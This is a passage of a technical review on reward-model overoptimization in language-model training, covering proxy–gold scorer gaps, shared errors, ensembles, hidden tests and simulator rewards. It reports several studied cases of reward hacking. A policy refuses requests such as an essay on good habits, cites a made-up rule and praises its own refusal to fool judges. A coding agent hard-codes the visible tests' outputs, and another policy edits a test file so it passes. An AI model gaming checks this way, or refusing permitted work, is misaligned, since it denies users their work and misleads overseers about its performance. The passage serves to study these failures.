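The data clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, but they hardly distinguish √log M from log M. For the smallest proxy, a statistical test found no difference between the two (adjusted p = 1.000 with clean labels), and log M fitted slightly better with noisy labels. For both larger proxies, the tests favored √log M with clean labels.

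The range of M explains much of the difficulty. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, log M only doubles, from 6.4 to 12.6, and √log M is nearly a linear function of log M. If ten peak scores evenly spaced in √log M followed the √log M law exactly, a linear fit to log M would still have an R² of about 0.998. The choice matters more for extrapolation. For a dataset a thousand times larger than the largest experiment's, the √log M curve predicts a further improvement 0.85 times as large as the whole improvement between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, while the log M curve predicts one 1.11 times as large.

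For the noisy labels, each winner was drawn at random with Bradley-Terry probabilities, and 33.6% of the labels differed from the clean ones. The √log M fits were looser than with clean labels, with R² between 0.947 and 0.963 rather than 0.970 to 0.992. Aouad and colleagues suggest that the noise has to average out before the pattern appears clearly, which would take more comparisons. Their theorem for noisy labels is compatible with this but doesn't specify how many more are needed.

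These experiments show little sign of the threshold near 2,000 comparisons. Aouad and colleagues spaced the ten smallest-proxy models evenly in √log M, which puts about three of them below 2,000. If the peak score had stayed flat across those three and then risen steadily, R² for the √log M curve would have been about 0.96, but it was 0.992. Their proxies started from much newer language models, which may need fewer comparisons to learn anything useful. The threshold therefore seems specific to the earlier set-up.

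The theory matches the experiment less closely than the high R² values suggest. Taken literally, it predicts no gain, because no response to the 128 test prompts had appeared in a comparison. A real proxy gains by generalizing from one answer to another, and the model represents this only through p, the chance that a compared answer also suits a new prompt. Aouad and colleagues don't measure p, and the fitted a and b absorb its effect. The gold scores also weren't normally distributed. In the four prompts the researchers examined, the distribution had a longer tail of bad answers than of good ones. The growth with M doesn't separate the effect of more comparisons from that of more prompts, because adding comparisons always meant adding prompts. Collecting more comparisons on the same prompts might produce a different curve.

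Developers therefore can't use the law to decide when to stop optimizing. The recommended divergence is about log(pM), which for 300,000 comparisons is 10.3 nats if p is 0.1 and 5.7 nats if p is 0.001. In best-of-n, these correspond to an n of about 82,000 and 800. The experiments tested how the peak score grows with M, not whether the peak falls at the recommended divergence. Aouad and colleagues also used the gold scorer to find each peak, and a developer working with human preferences doesn't have one.

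### Why the gold score falls

Gao and colleagues attach a cause to each coefficient. The proxy score rises roughly in proportion to d, and they interpret the gap between its slope and the smaller α as regressional Goodhart, the effect of selecting on noise. They attribute β mostly to extremal Goodhart, the proxy's failures on outputs unlike its training data. This is a reasonable guess, but the fitted coefficients can't separate the two causes, because rare, large glitches that are independent of quality would also bend the gold curve down and contribute to β.

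The gold score's initial rise is easier to explain, and it reveals little about the proxy. Mroueh (2024) proves in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* that no training algorithm can raise a reward by more than σ√(2K) if the reward's extreme values are at least as rare as a normal distribution's. Here K is the KL divergence from the starting policy, and σ² bounds the spread of the reward's scores under that policy. Perfect selection comes close to this limit. The best of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution averages 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, and the limit at the same divergence is 3.44. We would therefore expect any fairly good proxy to produce a gold score that at first rises in proportion to √K.

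To explain the fall, Mroueh has to add the assumption that the proxy increasingly overrates outputs as the policy moves away from its starting point. The gold score's limit then equals the rise minus a term that grows with divergence. This shows that growing overestimation is enough to cause a decline, but not why the proxy overestimates.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study proxy errors that are independent of true quality. If very large errors are sufficiently rare and quality has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty lets the optimal policy's true quality grow without limit. If the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large ones are more common, some policies can earn an arbitrarily high proxy score while being no better than the starting policy. The KL divergence between these policies and the starting policy can be close to zero, so a KL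 penalty would not rule them out.

If the proxy's errors are independent of the gold score, outputs with higher gold scores tend to have higher proxy scores, so best-of-n favors them on average. The mean gold score may rise and then lose its gains, but it can't fall below the starting policy's. The best-of-n formula does drop below the starting score once d exceeds α/β. If a measured curve also drops below it, the proxy must be overrating bad outputs more than good ones, as in the three-output example after n = 19.

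The theory behind the √log M law doesn't explain the decline either. Its proxy is each answer's expected gold score, given the comparisons. This proxy may be wrong about individual answers, but it predicts a policy's gold score correctly on average, so raising the proxy score never lowers the expected gold score. The gain levels off when the data run out. A real proxy can do worse because training on the same comparisons doesn't produce this ideal estimate.

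Coste and colleagues trained five proxies on identical data, changing only the random seed, which affects the order of the data and the initial values of the final layer. They then optimized either the lowest of the five scores or the average score minus a penalty for disagreement. Neither method overoptimized under best-of-n, even when a quarter of the labels were wrong. The final gold score was about 30% higher than with a single proxy when the labels were clean, and about 75% higher when they were noisy. A plain average of the five scores still overoptimized with noisy labels. Some of the damage from a single proxy must therefore come from errors that change with the random seed, because taking the lowest score can't remove an error that all five proxies share.

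## Errors that the gold scorer and the proxy share

The proxy and the gold scorer share an error when both misjudge the true quality of the same output. If five proxies all overrate a bad answer, taking the lowest of their scores doesn't help, but the gold score falls, so the experimenters can see that something has gone wrong. If the gold scorer overrates the answer too, its score doesn't fall, and the experimenters can't use it to detect the error.

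The proxy learns some of these errors from its labels, which contain the gold scorer's mistakes. Others arise when the two scorers started from related pretrained models or learned from similar data, because both may then make the same wrong guess about a kind of text that neither has seen. Gao and colleagues had this in mind when they warned that two reward models' errors may be correlated.

### The same proxy with a smaller gap

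The earlier example of best-of-16 sampling with a noisy proxy can show the effect. Let true quality have a variance of 1, and let the proxy score be true quality plus an independent error, also with a variance of 1, with everything normally distributed. This time the gold scorer is also imperfect. Its error is one component of the proxy's error and accounts for a fraction s of that error's variance.

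The covariance between the proxy and gold scores is then 1 + s, and the variance of the proxy score is 2, so the gold score rises by (1 + s)/2 times the gain in proxy score. True quality rises by half the gain in proxy score, whatever the value of s.

| Share of the proxy's error variance that the gold scorer has too | Proxy gain | Gold gain | Proxy–gold gap | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
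| 0% | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 40% | 2.50 | 1.75 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| 80% | 2.50 | 2.25 | 0.25 | 1.25 |

The proxy is equally inaccurate in every row, but the gap in the last row is a fifth of the gap in the first.

A shared error can also remove the decline in gold score that experimenters look for. In the three-output example, the proxy overrated the bad answer, and the mean gold score fell from 0.844 at n = 4 to 0.537 at n = 64. If the gold scorer had given that answer 0.95 instead of 0.4, the mean gold score would have kept rising, to 0.936 at n = 64, while true quality fell as before.

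Analyzing the scores alone cannot reveal an error that the gold scorer and the proxy share. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove this in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*. Each judge's score is the sum of true quality and that judge's error. Adding an amount to an output's true quality and subtracting it from every judge's error leaves all the scores unchanged. The same scores could therefore come from a good output that the judges rated correctly or a bad output that they all overrated.

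Researchers can sometimes catch a model's errors without outside information by looking for contradictions, since a model that affirms both a claim and its negation must be wrong about one of them. But *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that consistent errors leave no contradiction to find.

### Gold scorers on unfamiliar outputs

A gold scorer can also become unreliable without the proxy making the same mistake. The gold scorer was trained on ordinary text, and heavy optimization can produce text that is quite different. The gap between their scores may then widen or narrow. For instance, the gold scorer might underrate a good but unusual answer that the proxy scores correctly, and the experimenters would record overoptimization that hadn't happened.

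In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured how often a proxy and a gold scorer agreed about which of two answers was better. Their gold scorer was a version of Llama3-8B tuned on 57,000 preference pairs. They sorted a policy's answers by whether they contained any token that the proxy's training data would not support at that point in the text. The two scorers agreed on 75.91% of pairs without such tokens and 58.10% of pairs with them.

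Dai and colleagues count every disagreement with the gold scorer as an error by the proxy, as the method requires. But the gold scorer also learned from a limited set of answers, so some of the extra disagreement could come from the gold scorer's own errors.

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* reports a much clearer failure. The researchers trained Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to predict the scores from 0 to 9 that the gold judge, gpt-oss-120b, gave to answers, then used these smaller judges to train policies. Training with judges that scored answers without reasoning first led to ordinary overoptimization, and larger judges only delayed it. With judges that wrote out their reasoning before scoring, the gold score rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then rapidly, so by that measure reasoning appeared to have solved the problem.

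The researchers then read 100 outputs from one of these policies, a tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B. The policy consistently refused the user's request, including one for an essay on good habits, made up a rule that forbade it, and praised its own refusal. The gold judge's instructions already warned against manipulative answers, and the trick still worked after the researchers rewrote those instructions.

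The gold judge and the training judge shared this failure on unfamiliar outputs. The reasoning judges had first been trained to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning. When the researchers skipped that stage and rewarded the judges only for predicting the right score, the policies overoptimized in the usual way. Yet for the 4-billion-parameter judges, agreement with the gold judge on ordinary answers was almost the same with imitation (85.9, where 100 is perfect) as without it (85.1). One explanation is that imitation passed on the gold judge's errors along with its standards, so both judges overrated the same answers. The researchers did not test this.

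### Judges from the same family as the gold

Raychev and colleagues ran a similar comparison in October 2026 and got the opposite result. Their gold judge was Qwen3-32B, which they tuned on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories to predict which story in each pair had more votes. It output its verdict without reasoning first. They then used it to label about 21,800 other pairs and trained the proxy judges on those labels. The proxies and the policies were also Qwen3 models.

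Some proxy judges answered directly and were trained to copy the gold judge's verdicts. Others reasoned before answering and were trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct verdict. The reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge on held-out pairs more often than the direct ones did at every size.

The researchers then used both kinds to train policies by online DPO. The policy wrote two new stories for a prompt, the proxy chose between them, and a DPO update made the chosen story more probable. Every 10 steps the policy wrote stories for a fixed set of prompts, and the gold judge compared them with stories from other runs and stages. The researchers converted these verdicts into Elo ratings, where a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of comparisons. The table gives the lead of the policy trained by the direct judge, with each policy taken at its highest-rated point.

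| Policy size | Proxy size | Lead with the direct judge | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 4 billion | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7 billion | 4 billion | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4 billion | 0.6 billion | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4 billion | 1.7 billion | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4 billion | 4 billion | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4 billion | 8 billion | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4 billion | 14 billion | 269 | 128 to 488 |
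| 8 billion | 4 billion | 302 | 158 to 573 |

Training with the direct judge produced the better policy in seven of the eight settings, and in five of them the interval excludes zero. The intervals account only for the limited number of comparisons, not for differences between training runs, and each row compares a single pair of runs.

Accuracy was a poor predictor of a judge's usefulness, even among judges of the same kind. A reasoning judge that matched 79.2% of the gold labels trained a better policy than a later version of the same judge that matched 82.3%. Raychev and colleagues point out that accuracy counts all mistakes equally, although some pairs change the policy more than others. Accuracy was also measured on held-out pairs of stories written by people, whereas during training the judge compared stories written by the policy.

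The winning policies did not obviously produce good writing. When the policy and the direct judge each had 4 billion parameters, 94% of the stories the policy generated at its highest-rated point began with the same line.

Raychev and colleagues also used a second judge, a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, to compare the best policies in two settings on 40 prompts each. It chose the direct judge's policy 17 times with 4-billion-parameter proxies and 25 times with 14-billion-parameter proxies, for a total of 42 out of 80, or 52.5% (95% interval 42% to 63%). The policy's leads under the gold judge were 135 and 269 points, which would have produced about 60 wins if the second judge had fully shared the gold judge's preferences, or about 50 if both leads were at the bottom of their intervals. The second judge's choices therefore gave the gold ranking little support, although 80 comparisons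 are too few to reject it.

Raychev and colleagues limit their claim to the gold judge's ratings, partly because its 79% agreement with Reddit votes was measured on stories written by people. The gold judge also shared a model family with the direct proxies, and like them it answered without reasoning. The researchers suggest that on unusual text, tuned judges may fall back on the preferences of the models they started from. If the gold judge and the direct proxies both did so, the policies could have earned high ratings by matching Qwen3's preferences rather than readers'. The second judge came from the same family and also answered without reasoning, so it might share those preferences.

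The two studies disagree about whether reasoning helps, but in both, the proxies most like the gold judge trained the policies that it rated highest. In one study, the gold judge, gpt-oss-120b, reasons, and the successful proxies had copied its reasoning. In the other, the gold judge, a tuned Qwen3-32B, answers directly, as did the proxies that usually did best. Shared error would produce this pattern, but the studies also differ in their tasks and training methods, and a proxy that resembles the gold judge could simply be a more accurate copy of it.

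### Ensembles as a test case

Combining the scores of several reward models can remove only the errors on which they differ, so an ensemble gives some idea of how much error they share. Afrin and Shihab use a standard formula for this. If J judges have errors of equal variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the error of their mean score has variance

σ² × (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J).

Averaging five judges with independent errors reduces the error variance from σ² to 0.2σ². If the errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.6, averaging reduces the variance only to 0.68σ², and adding more judges cannot bring it below 0.6σ². Afrin and Shihab estimated the correlations among four real reward models and found that the four were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones.

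Penalizing disagreement among judges doesn't remove shared errors, because judges that make the same error agree. Similarly, Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that as more proxies from the same source are averaged, the optimal policy's gold score approaches what it would be if the policy had optimized that source's typical proxy. If the typical proxy is biased, a larger ensemble only brings the policy closer to the biased result.

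In October 2023, Coste and colleagues concluded that cautious ensembles of five proxies, which take the lowest score or penalize disagreement, practically eliminate overoptimization. With reinforcement learning, the ensembles also needed a KL penalty, but with only a twentieth of the weight that a single proxy required. Two months later, in *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues concluded that ensembles reduce overoptimization but don't eliminate it.

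To test how much depends on pretraining, Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes. The five models at each size differed only in the random seed, which determined their initial parameters and the sample of text they saw. They then tuned each model five times on the same data, producing 25 reward models per size and task.

For a given size and task, all 25 reward models were about equally accurate on held-out examples. But two reward models from different pretraining runs picked different best answers out of 16 more than half the time. When one reward model picked the answers, others from its own pretraining run scored those answers higher than reward models from other runs did. All 25 had the same architecture and tuning data, so this is direct evidence that shared pretraining leads to shared errors.

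Ensembles of reward models from different pretraining runs worked better than ensembles from a single run. In a test on summaries of Reddit posts with 3-billion-parameter reward models, summaries chosen by best-of-n selection beat the starting policy's summaries 90% of the time when the ensemble's members came from different pretraining runs, 87.3% when they came from the same run, and 85.3% with a single reward model.

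Even the more varied ensembles shared errors. After reinforcement learning for helpfulness, about half of the policy's answers were lists, compared with about 8% in the preference data. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length. A policy trained to keep news summaries factually consistent wrote shorter ones with fewer numbers, which gave it fewer chances to be wrong. All five members of the ensemble gave higher scores to these changes, so combining their scores didn't prevent the changes.

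The two studies differ in most parts of their design.

| | Coste and colleagues | Eisenstein and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of the proxies | The same Pythia model for all five | The same T5 run for all five, or a different run for each |
| Source of the labels | A gold reward model of 7 billion parameters | People, for helpfulness and Reddit summaries |
| Label noise | None, or 25% of labels flipped at random | Whatever mistakes and biases people have |
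| Evaluation | The same gold reward model | A larger T5 reward model with the same training data, and PaLM-2-Large |

Differences in pretraining can't easily explain the disagreement, because the Pythia proxies were less varied than the best T5 ensembles and so should have been worse at preventing overoptimization.

Shared errors are more likely to come from the source of the labels. Suppose the gold reward model overrates long answers. Proxies trained on its labels will learn to do the same, the policy will write longer answers, and the gold score will rise. Coste and colleagues would record this as an improvement. Eisenstein and colleagues could recognize this kind of change as a fault because they compared the outputs with the preference data and judged them by eye.

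Noise in the labels may matter for a similar reason. If human labelers slightly prefer longer summaries, all five proxies can end up wrongly favoring length. Labels flipped at random don't cause a shared error like this because they don't favor any kind of text.

Eisenstein and colleagues used two evaluators, which provide a more direct test. The larger T5 model served much like a gold scorer and had the same architecture and training data as the proxies. PaLM-2-Large was not trained on that preference data, and it measured more overoptimization in the reinforcement learning runs than the T5 model did. Eisenstein and colleagues concluded that an evaluator tuned on the same preferences as the proxies can overestimate how well a policy is doing.

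Evaluation is only part of the explanation, because some overoptimization appeared with ensembles even when the larger T5 model was used for scoring, mostly when the ensemble members shared a pretraining run. Eisenstein and colleagues also trained each policy roughly to convergence, while Coste and colleagues stopped after a fixed number of steps, usually 3,000.

Later work casts further doubt on the stronger claim, even when a fixed gold scorer evaluates the policies. Dai and colleagues tried both cautious rules with four proxies, at three proxy sizes, and their policies still overoptimized. This may not contradict Coste and colleagues, whose ensembles needed a small KL penalty as well, because Dai and colleagues tested the KL penalty as a separate method.

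In 2026, Afrin and Shihab did find some benefit from averaging judges' scores, on school mathematics problems with answers that a program could check. The average of five judges' scores picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than a single judge's score did. No other way of combining the five scores was clearly better than the plain average. The model writing the answers was weak, with only 3% of its answers correct, so the result may not hold for stronger models.

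### Checks that researchers can run

Researchers can score the same outputs with a second gold scorer from another model family. If the second scorer's ratings fall while the first's keep rising, at least one scorer is wrong about the outputs from late in optimization, and the original claim needs more support. Eisenstein and colleagues used PaLM-2-Large for this purpose.

Agreement between the two is weaker evidence, because models from different families often share errors too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that judges overestimate the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, since a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same one. The effect was strongest for models from the judge's own provider or family, but it also appeared with other models. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared ordinary language models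 with a cheaper type of judge called a decision model. The language models came from other companies but repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors.

The policy that refused every request also did well with a second judge, GPT-4.1. On a benchmark with different prompts and a different scoring method, GPT-4.1 preferred the policy's creative writing to Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time. GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b both come from OpenAI, so this was not a clean test across model families, but a researcher who relied on GPT-4.1 would still have been badly misled.

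Disagreement can be hard to interpret too. Afrin and Shihab compared two judges from different families and found a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. On the open-ended prompts, the judges tended to rank answers in opposite orders, and their scores don't show which judge was closer to the truth.

Another check compares the gold scorer with its untuned parent, the model before training on preference data. Raychev and colleagues propose this for their gold judge but have not done it. Both models would judge the same pairs of human stories, early policy outputs and late policy outputs, with each pair shown in both orders. Suppose they agreed on 65% of the human pairs and 90% of the late pairs. That would suggest that on late outputs the gold judge falls back on its parent's preferences instead of applying what it learned from Reddit votes. It would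 not prove that the late stories were bad, because the parent's preferences might suit them or the late pairs might be easier to judge.

The comparison is easy to run because it needs no human labels and the researchers already have both models. However, it can only detect changes in the gold scorer's behavior. It would miss any bias that tuning did not change, because both versions would share it.

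Neither check can replace reading the outputs. A modest sample is enough to find a common fault, though it may miss a rare one. If 5% of outputs have a fault, someone who reads 100 has a 99% chance of seeing at least one example. The sample should come from late in training, because early outputs still resemble the gold scorer's training text. Simple counts can help the reader decide where to look. Eisenstein and colleagues tracked length and the use of lists, and Raychev and colleagues looked for repeated opening lines. But a count finds only what someone has thought to measure, and the researchers found the invented rules in the refusing policy's answers by reading them.

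## Gold scores from correct answers, hidden tests and simulators

Researchers can score mathematics problems against known answers, programs by running them, and behavior in simulated environments by a true reward they wrote themselves. A policy can't raise these scores by finding text that a network overrates. For example, a made-up refusal that fools a learned judge would score zero on a check that compares the final answer with a known number.

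### Known answers in mathematics

For a problem with a known answer, the gold score is 1 if the final answer matches and 0 if it doesn't. The average score is the share of correct answers, so researchers don't have to choose between probabilities and log odds, as they do with a sentiment classifier.

Researchers can also calculate how well a perfect proxy would do. If a policy solves a problem one time in ten, 16 independent attempts include at least one correct answer with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁶, so a perfect proxy would select a correct answer about 81% of the time. More attempts can only add correct answers, so if accuracy falls as the number of attempts grows, the proxy must be scoring some wrong answers above correct ones.

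An informal best-of-n experiment found such a fall. The experimenter had Zephyr 1.6B, a model weak at mathematics, write solutions to problems from the MATH dataset. The proxy was a classifier trained on about 15,000 pairs of correct and incorrect solutions. For each new problem from the same dataset, the experimenter kept the solution the classifier scored highest out of n and checked its final answer. As n grew, the share of correct answers often rose and then fell.

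The experimenter then changed the proxy so that it penalized good solutions. Each solution's score became (1 − ε) × W − ε × S, where W is the weak classifier's score and S is either a much stronger classifier's score or the true correctness of the answer. Even a very small ε greatly reduced the share of correct answers before W dropped noticeably. This can happen when solutions have nearly equal W scores. Suppose a correct solution has W = 0.91 and S = 0.9, and an incorrect one has W = 0.90 and S = 0.1. The incorrect solution gets the higher score once ε exceeds about 0.012, and choosing it lowers W by only 0.01.

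The experimenter gave several reasons why this is not analogous to realistic problems. Best-of-n doesn't capture the dynamics of real training. Developers rarely face a hostile reward model that imitates a weaker one, and if they did, they could probably train on the signal it had learned from. The model they can't trust is more often the one writing the answers. It would have to produce subtly bad reasoning as it wrote, which is probably harder than misranking finished solutions. The experimenter also combined the two scores with a formula instead of training a strong model to imitate the weak one. Finally, mathematics is not much like the reasoning that people find hard to evaluate.

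*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) measured the decline on three benchmarks, using Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as the policy and a public OpenAssistant reward model as the proxy.

| Benchmark | Highest accuracy at any n | Accuracy at n = 512 |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 79.3% | 71.5% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5% | 8.5% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning tasks) | 17.3% | 1.7% |

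By the best-of-n formula, best-of-512 sampling stays within 5.2 nats of the starting policy, so accuracy can fall without extreme optimization. But the OpenAssistant model learned from people's rankings of chat answers, so its gap from the gold includes any difference between what people prefer and what is correct. The informal experiment avoided that difference by training its classifier on correctness.

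The BIG-Bench Hard figures also look suspiciously low. Most of its tasks have only a few possible answers, so even 17.3% is probably worse than random guessing. The check may have marked some correct answers wrong because of their format, which would be an error in the gold score.

A matching answer is also weak evidence that the reasoning behind it is sound. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) studied explanations of decisions made by access rules, which allow or block an action according to ten features such as the user's role. The rules cover only 124,416 combinations of features, so a program can list every minimal set of features that is enough to determine a decision. The gold score compares the reasons a model cites with those sets. Checking the decision alone ranked the worse explanation higher 50.4% of the time, no better than chance.

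Arunkumar and colleagues also trained a policy with a proxy that rewarded citing enough features to settle the decision but did not penalize irrelevant ones. The policy added irrelevant features to its explanations, and the proxy score reached 0.940 while the gold score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. They acknowledge that such an exact gold score has limited generality, since few kinds of explanation have a complete list of right reasons.

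In mathematics training, the reward is usually the answer check itself, which leaves almost no gap between proxy and gold to study. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) created a gap by giving the policy an arithmetic puzzle and a test file it could edit. The proxy was whether the test passed, and the gold score was whether the answer solved the original puzzle, which the policy couldn't change. Eventually, 96.3% of one policy's attempts passed the test without solving the puzzle.

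### Tests the policy never sees

When a policy writes programs, researchers can let it work against one set of tests and keep a stricter set hidden. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) does this for 30 programming tasks, from a small data parser to an operating system kernel. The visible tests check features one at a time. The hidden tests combine those features in ways that the written specification already requires. The gap is the percentage of visible tests passed minus the percentage of hidden tests passed.

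Nearly every coding agent passed almost all the visible tests, but Claude Code, for example, had average gaps of roughly 43 to 48 percentage points. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks whose reference solution had under 10,000 lines of code, and 100 points on those with over 25,000. The 90th percentile of the gap grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in lines of code, though the fit was loose (R² = 0.21).

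Zhao and colleagues count any positive gap as reward hacking, which is too broad because the hidden tests are harder, and a mediocre program written without cheating would also do worse on them. One agent plainly cheated by writing a C compiler that stored the expected outputs of the visible tests in a table. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. But deliberate exploits like this were rare, and more of the gaps came from features that worked separately but failed together. A gap of zero isn't reassuring by itself, because a program that fails every test also has a gap of zero.

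Hidden tests are also incomplete. Claude Opus 4.6 had written another C compiler, under human supervision, that passed all of the more than 900 programs in a standard compiler test suite. The compiler passed only 83.3% of the hidden tests in *SpecBench*, mainly because it accepted invalid programs, such as one that passes three arguments to a function that takes two. The standard suite checks only that valid programs run correctly, so the compiler would have had a perfect score if that suite had been the gold scorer. Zhao and colleagues caution that their hidden tests can't prove a program correct either.

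The same problem affects SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 tasks in which a model fixes a real software fault. Arunkumar and colleagues cite a finding that the tests for 28.5% of these tasks accept an incorrect fix. *Probe to Generate* (2026) gives an example from the web framework Django. The developers' tests check the output of a function that makes special characters safe to display, but not the later code that turns web addresses into links, so a fix that neglects the later code passes every test.

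Stricter tests catch more wrong fixes, but they can also reject correct ones. *SWE-ABS* (2026) strengthened the tests for this benchmark, and about 20% of the fixes that had previously passed (2,184 of 11,041) then failed. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out that the new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks were at first tied to details of the reference fix, so they could have failed valid alternatives. The researchers revised or removed those tests before the main evaluation.

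### Intended rewards in simulated environments

In a simulator, designers can write the gold score as a formula for what they intend and calculate it from everything that happens in the simulated world. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) did an early systematic study of this kind in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They wrote nine proxies for four environments, trained policies on each proxy, and scored the policies with the true reward. To vary the strength of optimization, they mainly changed the size of the policy's network, by a factor of 100 to 10,000 depending on the environment.

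| Environment | True reward | Proxy | Did the true reward fall in larger networks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Short commutes, little acceleration | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No |
| Traffic | Same | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Yes, sharply |
| Traffic | Same | Average speed in place of commute time | Yes, sharply |
| Traffic | Same | Speed measured only near a merge | Yes, sharply |
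| Pandemic | Low economic, health and political costs | Too little weight on health | No |
| Pandemic | Same | No political cost | Yes, sharply |
| Riverraid, a video game | Points, with smooth movement | Too little weight on smooth movement | No |
| Riverraid | Points | Survival with little shooting | No |
| Blood glucose | Low expected cost of treatment | Health risk alone | Yes |

Five of the nine proxies failed, four of them abruptly. In the traffic task scored by average speed, only the larger networks learned to block the on-ramp. Suppose 19 cars are on the highway and one is waiting to merge. If it merges and all 20 cars slow to 20 meters per second, the average speed is 20. If it stays put and the others drive at 25, the average is 23.75, but the waiting driver never arrives.

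A "no" in the table applies only to network size. When Pan and colleagues trained longer on the Riverraid proxy that underweighted smooth movement, the true reward rose at first and then fell.

They also considered whether the failed proxies had been poor measures from the start. For each network size, they compared a version of the policy from the first 1% of training with the version that had the highest proxy reward. They ran each version 30 times and calculated the correlation between proxy and true reward. The correlation was lower after training but usually still high. Of the four environments, only the merging task with average speed as the proxy had a negative correlation. The other failures happened despite a positive correlation.

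This is possible because the correlation compares runs of one policy, while optimization moves from one policy to another. Suppose three early runs have proxy rewards of 1, 2 and 3 and true rewards of 5, 6 and 7. After training, three more runs have proxy rewards of 4, 5 and 6 and true rewards of 1, 2 and 3. The correlation is 1 both before and after training, but the average true reward has dropped from 6 to 2. Pooling all six runs gives a correlation of −0.63, but a designer could calculate this only after the true reward had dropped.

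Laidlaw and colleagues later used three of these simulators to measure the losses. In all three, the proxy correlated positively with the true reward under a base policy. The table gives the median true reward; higher values are better.

| Simulator | Base policy | Trained on the proxy | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −2.65 |
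| Blood glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −43.4 |

The last column gives an idea of what a better proxy could have achieved.

Laidlaw and colleagues found that average speed was positively correlated with the true reward, while Pan and colleagues had found a negative correlation. The results needn't conflict, because Laidlaw and colleagues measured the correlation moment by moment under a model of human driving, whereas Pan and colleagues compared whole runs of trained policies.

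Results in the glucose simulator also depend on which reward the designers choose as gold. Pan and colleagues took the view of a patient who struggles to afford insulin. Their proxy was the patient's health risk, and their true reward was the expected cost of treatment, including hospital visits. Laidlaw and colleagues made health the true reward and used a proxy that prioritized saving money on insulin. A policy that spends heavily to protect health could therefore fail in the first study and succeed in the second. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, avoid relying on a single true reward during training by preparing the policy for the worst of all the rewards that have a given correlation with the proxy.

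Simulators can also contain bugs. In Riverraid, some policies trained to survive with little shooting found a way to halt their plane at the start of the level while the game ran on. The game score would reveal the bug, because a halted plane passes no checkpoints, but a true reward for survival alone would not reveal it.

### Comparison with a sentiment classifier

| | Sentiment classifier | Known answer | Hidden tests | Simulator reward |
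|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can a policy exploit the gold? | Yes, even with nonsense | Rarely, mainly by reaching the right answer through bad reasoning | Yes, wherever tests are missing | Yes, through bugs and omitted consequences |
| How much of quality does it cover? | Positivity | Correctness of the final answer | Behavior that the tests exercise | Whatever the formula includes |
| How hard is it to learn? | Easy | Hard | Hard | Depends on whether the proxy can observe the terms in the formula |
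| What does it cost? | Very little | Little, once people have written problems and answers | Test writing and computing time | Expert work to build the simulator, then computing time |

Correctness is hard to learn because one wrong sign can ruin a solution that otherwise reads well. A proxy that can't follow the steps has to rely on what correct solutions usually look like. In the informal experiment, the classifier trained on 15,000 pairs still made enough errors for accuracy to fall, whereas for sentiment 5,000 human choices had worked about as well as 20,000. The correct answer also depends entirely on the prompt. In these respects a known answer is a more realistic target than sentiment, although it still doesn't require a proxy to weigh one good quality against another.

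Hidden tests take much more work to prepare. Zhao and colleagues needed 2,783 of them for 30 tasks, plus reference programs of up to 110,000 lines to show that a solution could pass them all. Running the agents cost $38,904.

### Qualities without an answer key

Taste, tact and usefulness can't be checked against an answer key. A program can check whether a letter of condolence gives the right date for the funeral, but not whether the letter would comfort the family. Even for code, *Do Newer Models Produce Better Patches?* (2026) describes passing tests as a necessary first step but not a complete basis for judging a fix. A working fix can still be too tangled for the next programmer to change safely.

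*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do science, describes a "reliability cliff", where agreement with ground truth drops sharply once a program can no longer verify the reward. Developers therefore can't use results from mathematics and code to predict how large the gap will be for a condolence letter. Measuring it would require either a learned gold scorer, which would introduce its own errors, or human readers.

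## Checking gold-scorer results against human judgements

A few research teams have had people judge a model's outputs as optimization proceeds. Their results confirm that overoptimization happens, and suggest that a carefully designed simulation can rank training methods in nearly the same order as people do. A simulation is much worse at predicting when quality will peak, partly because the peak depends on how noisy the training labels are.

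### Human approval of summaries

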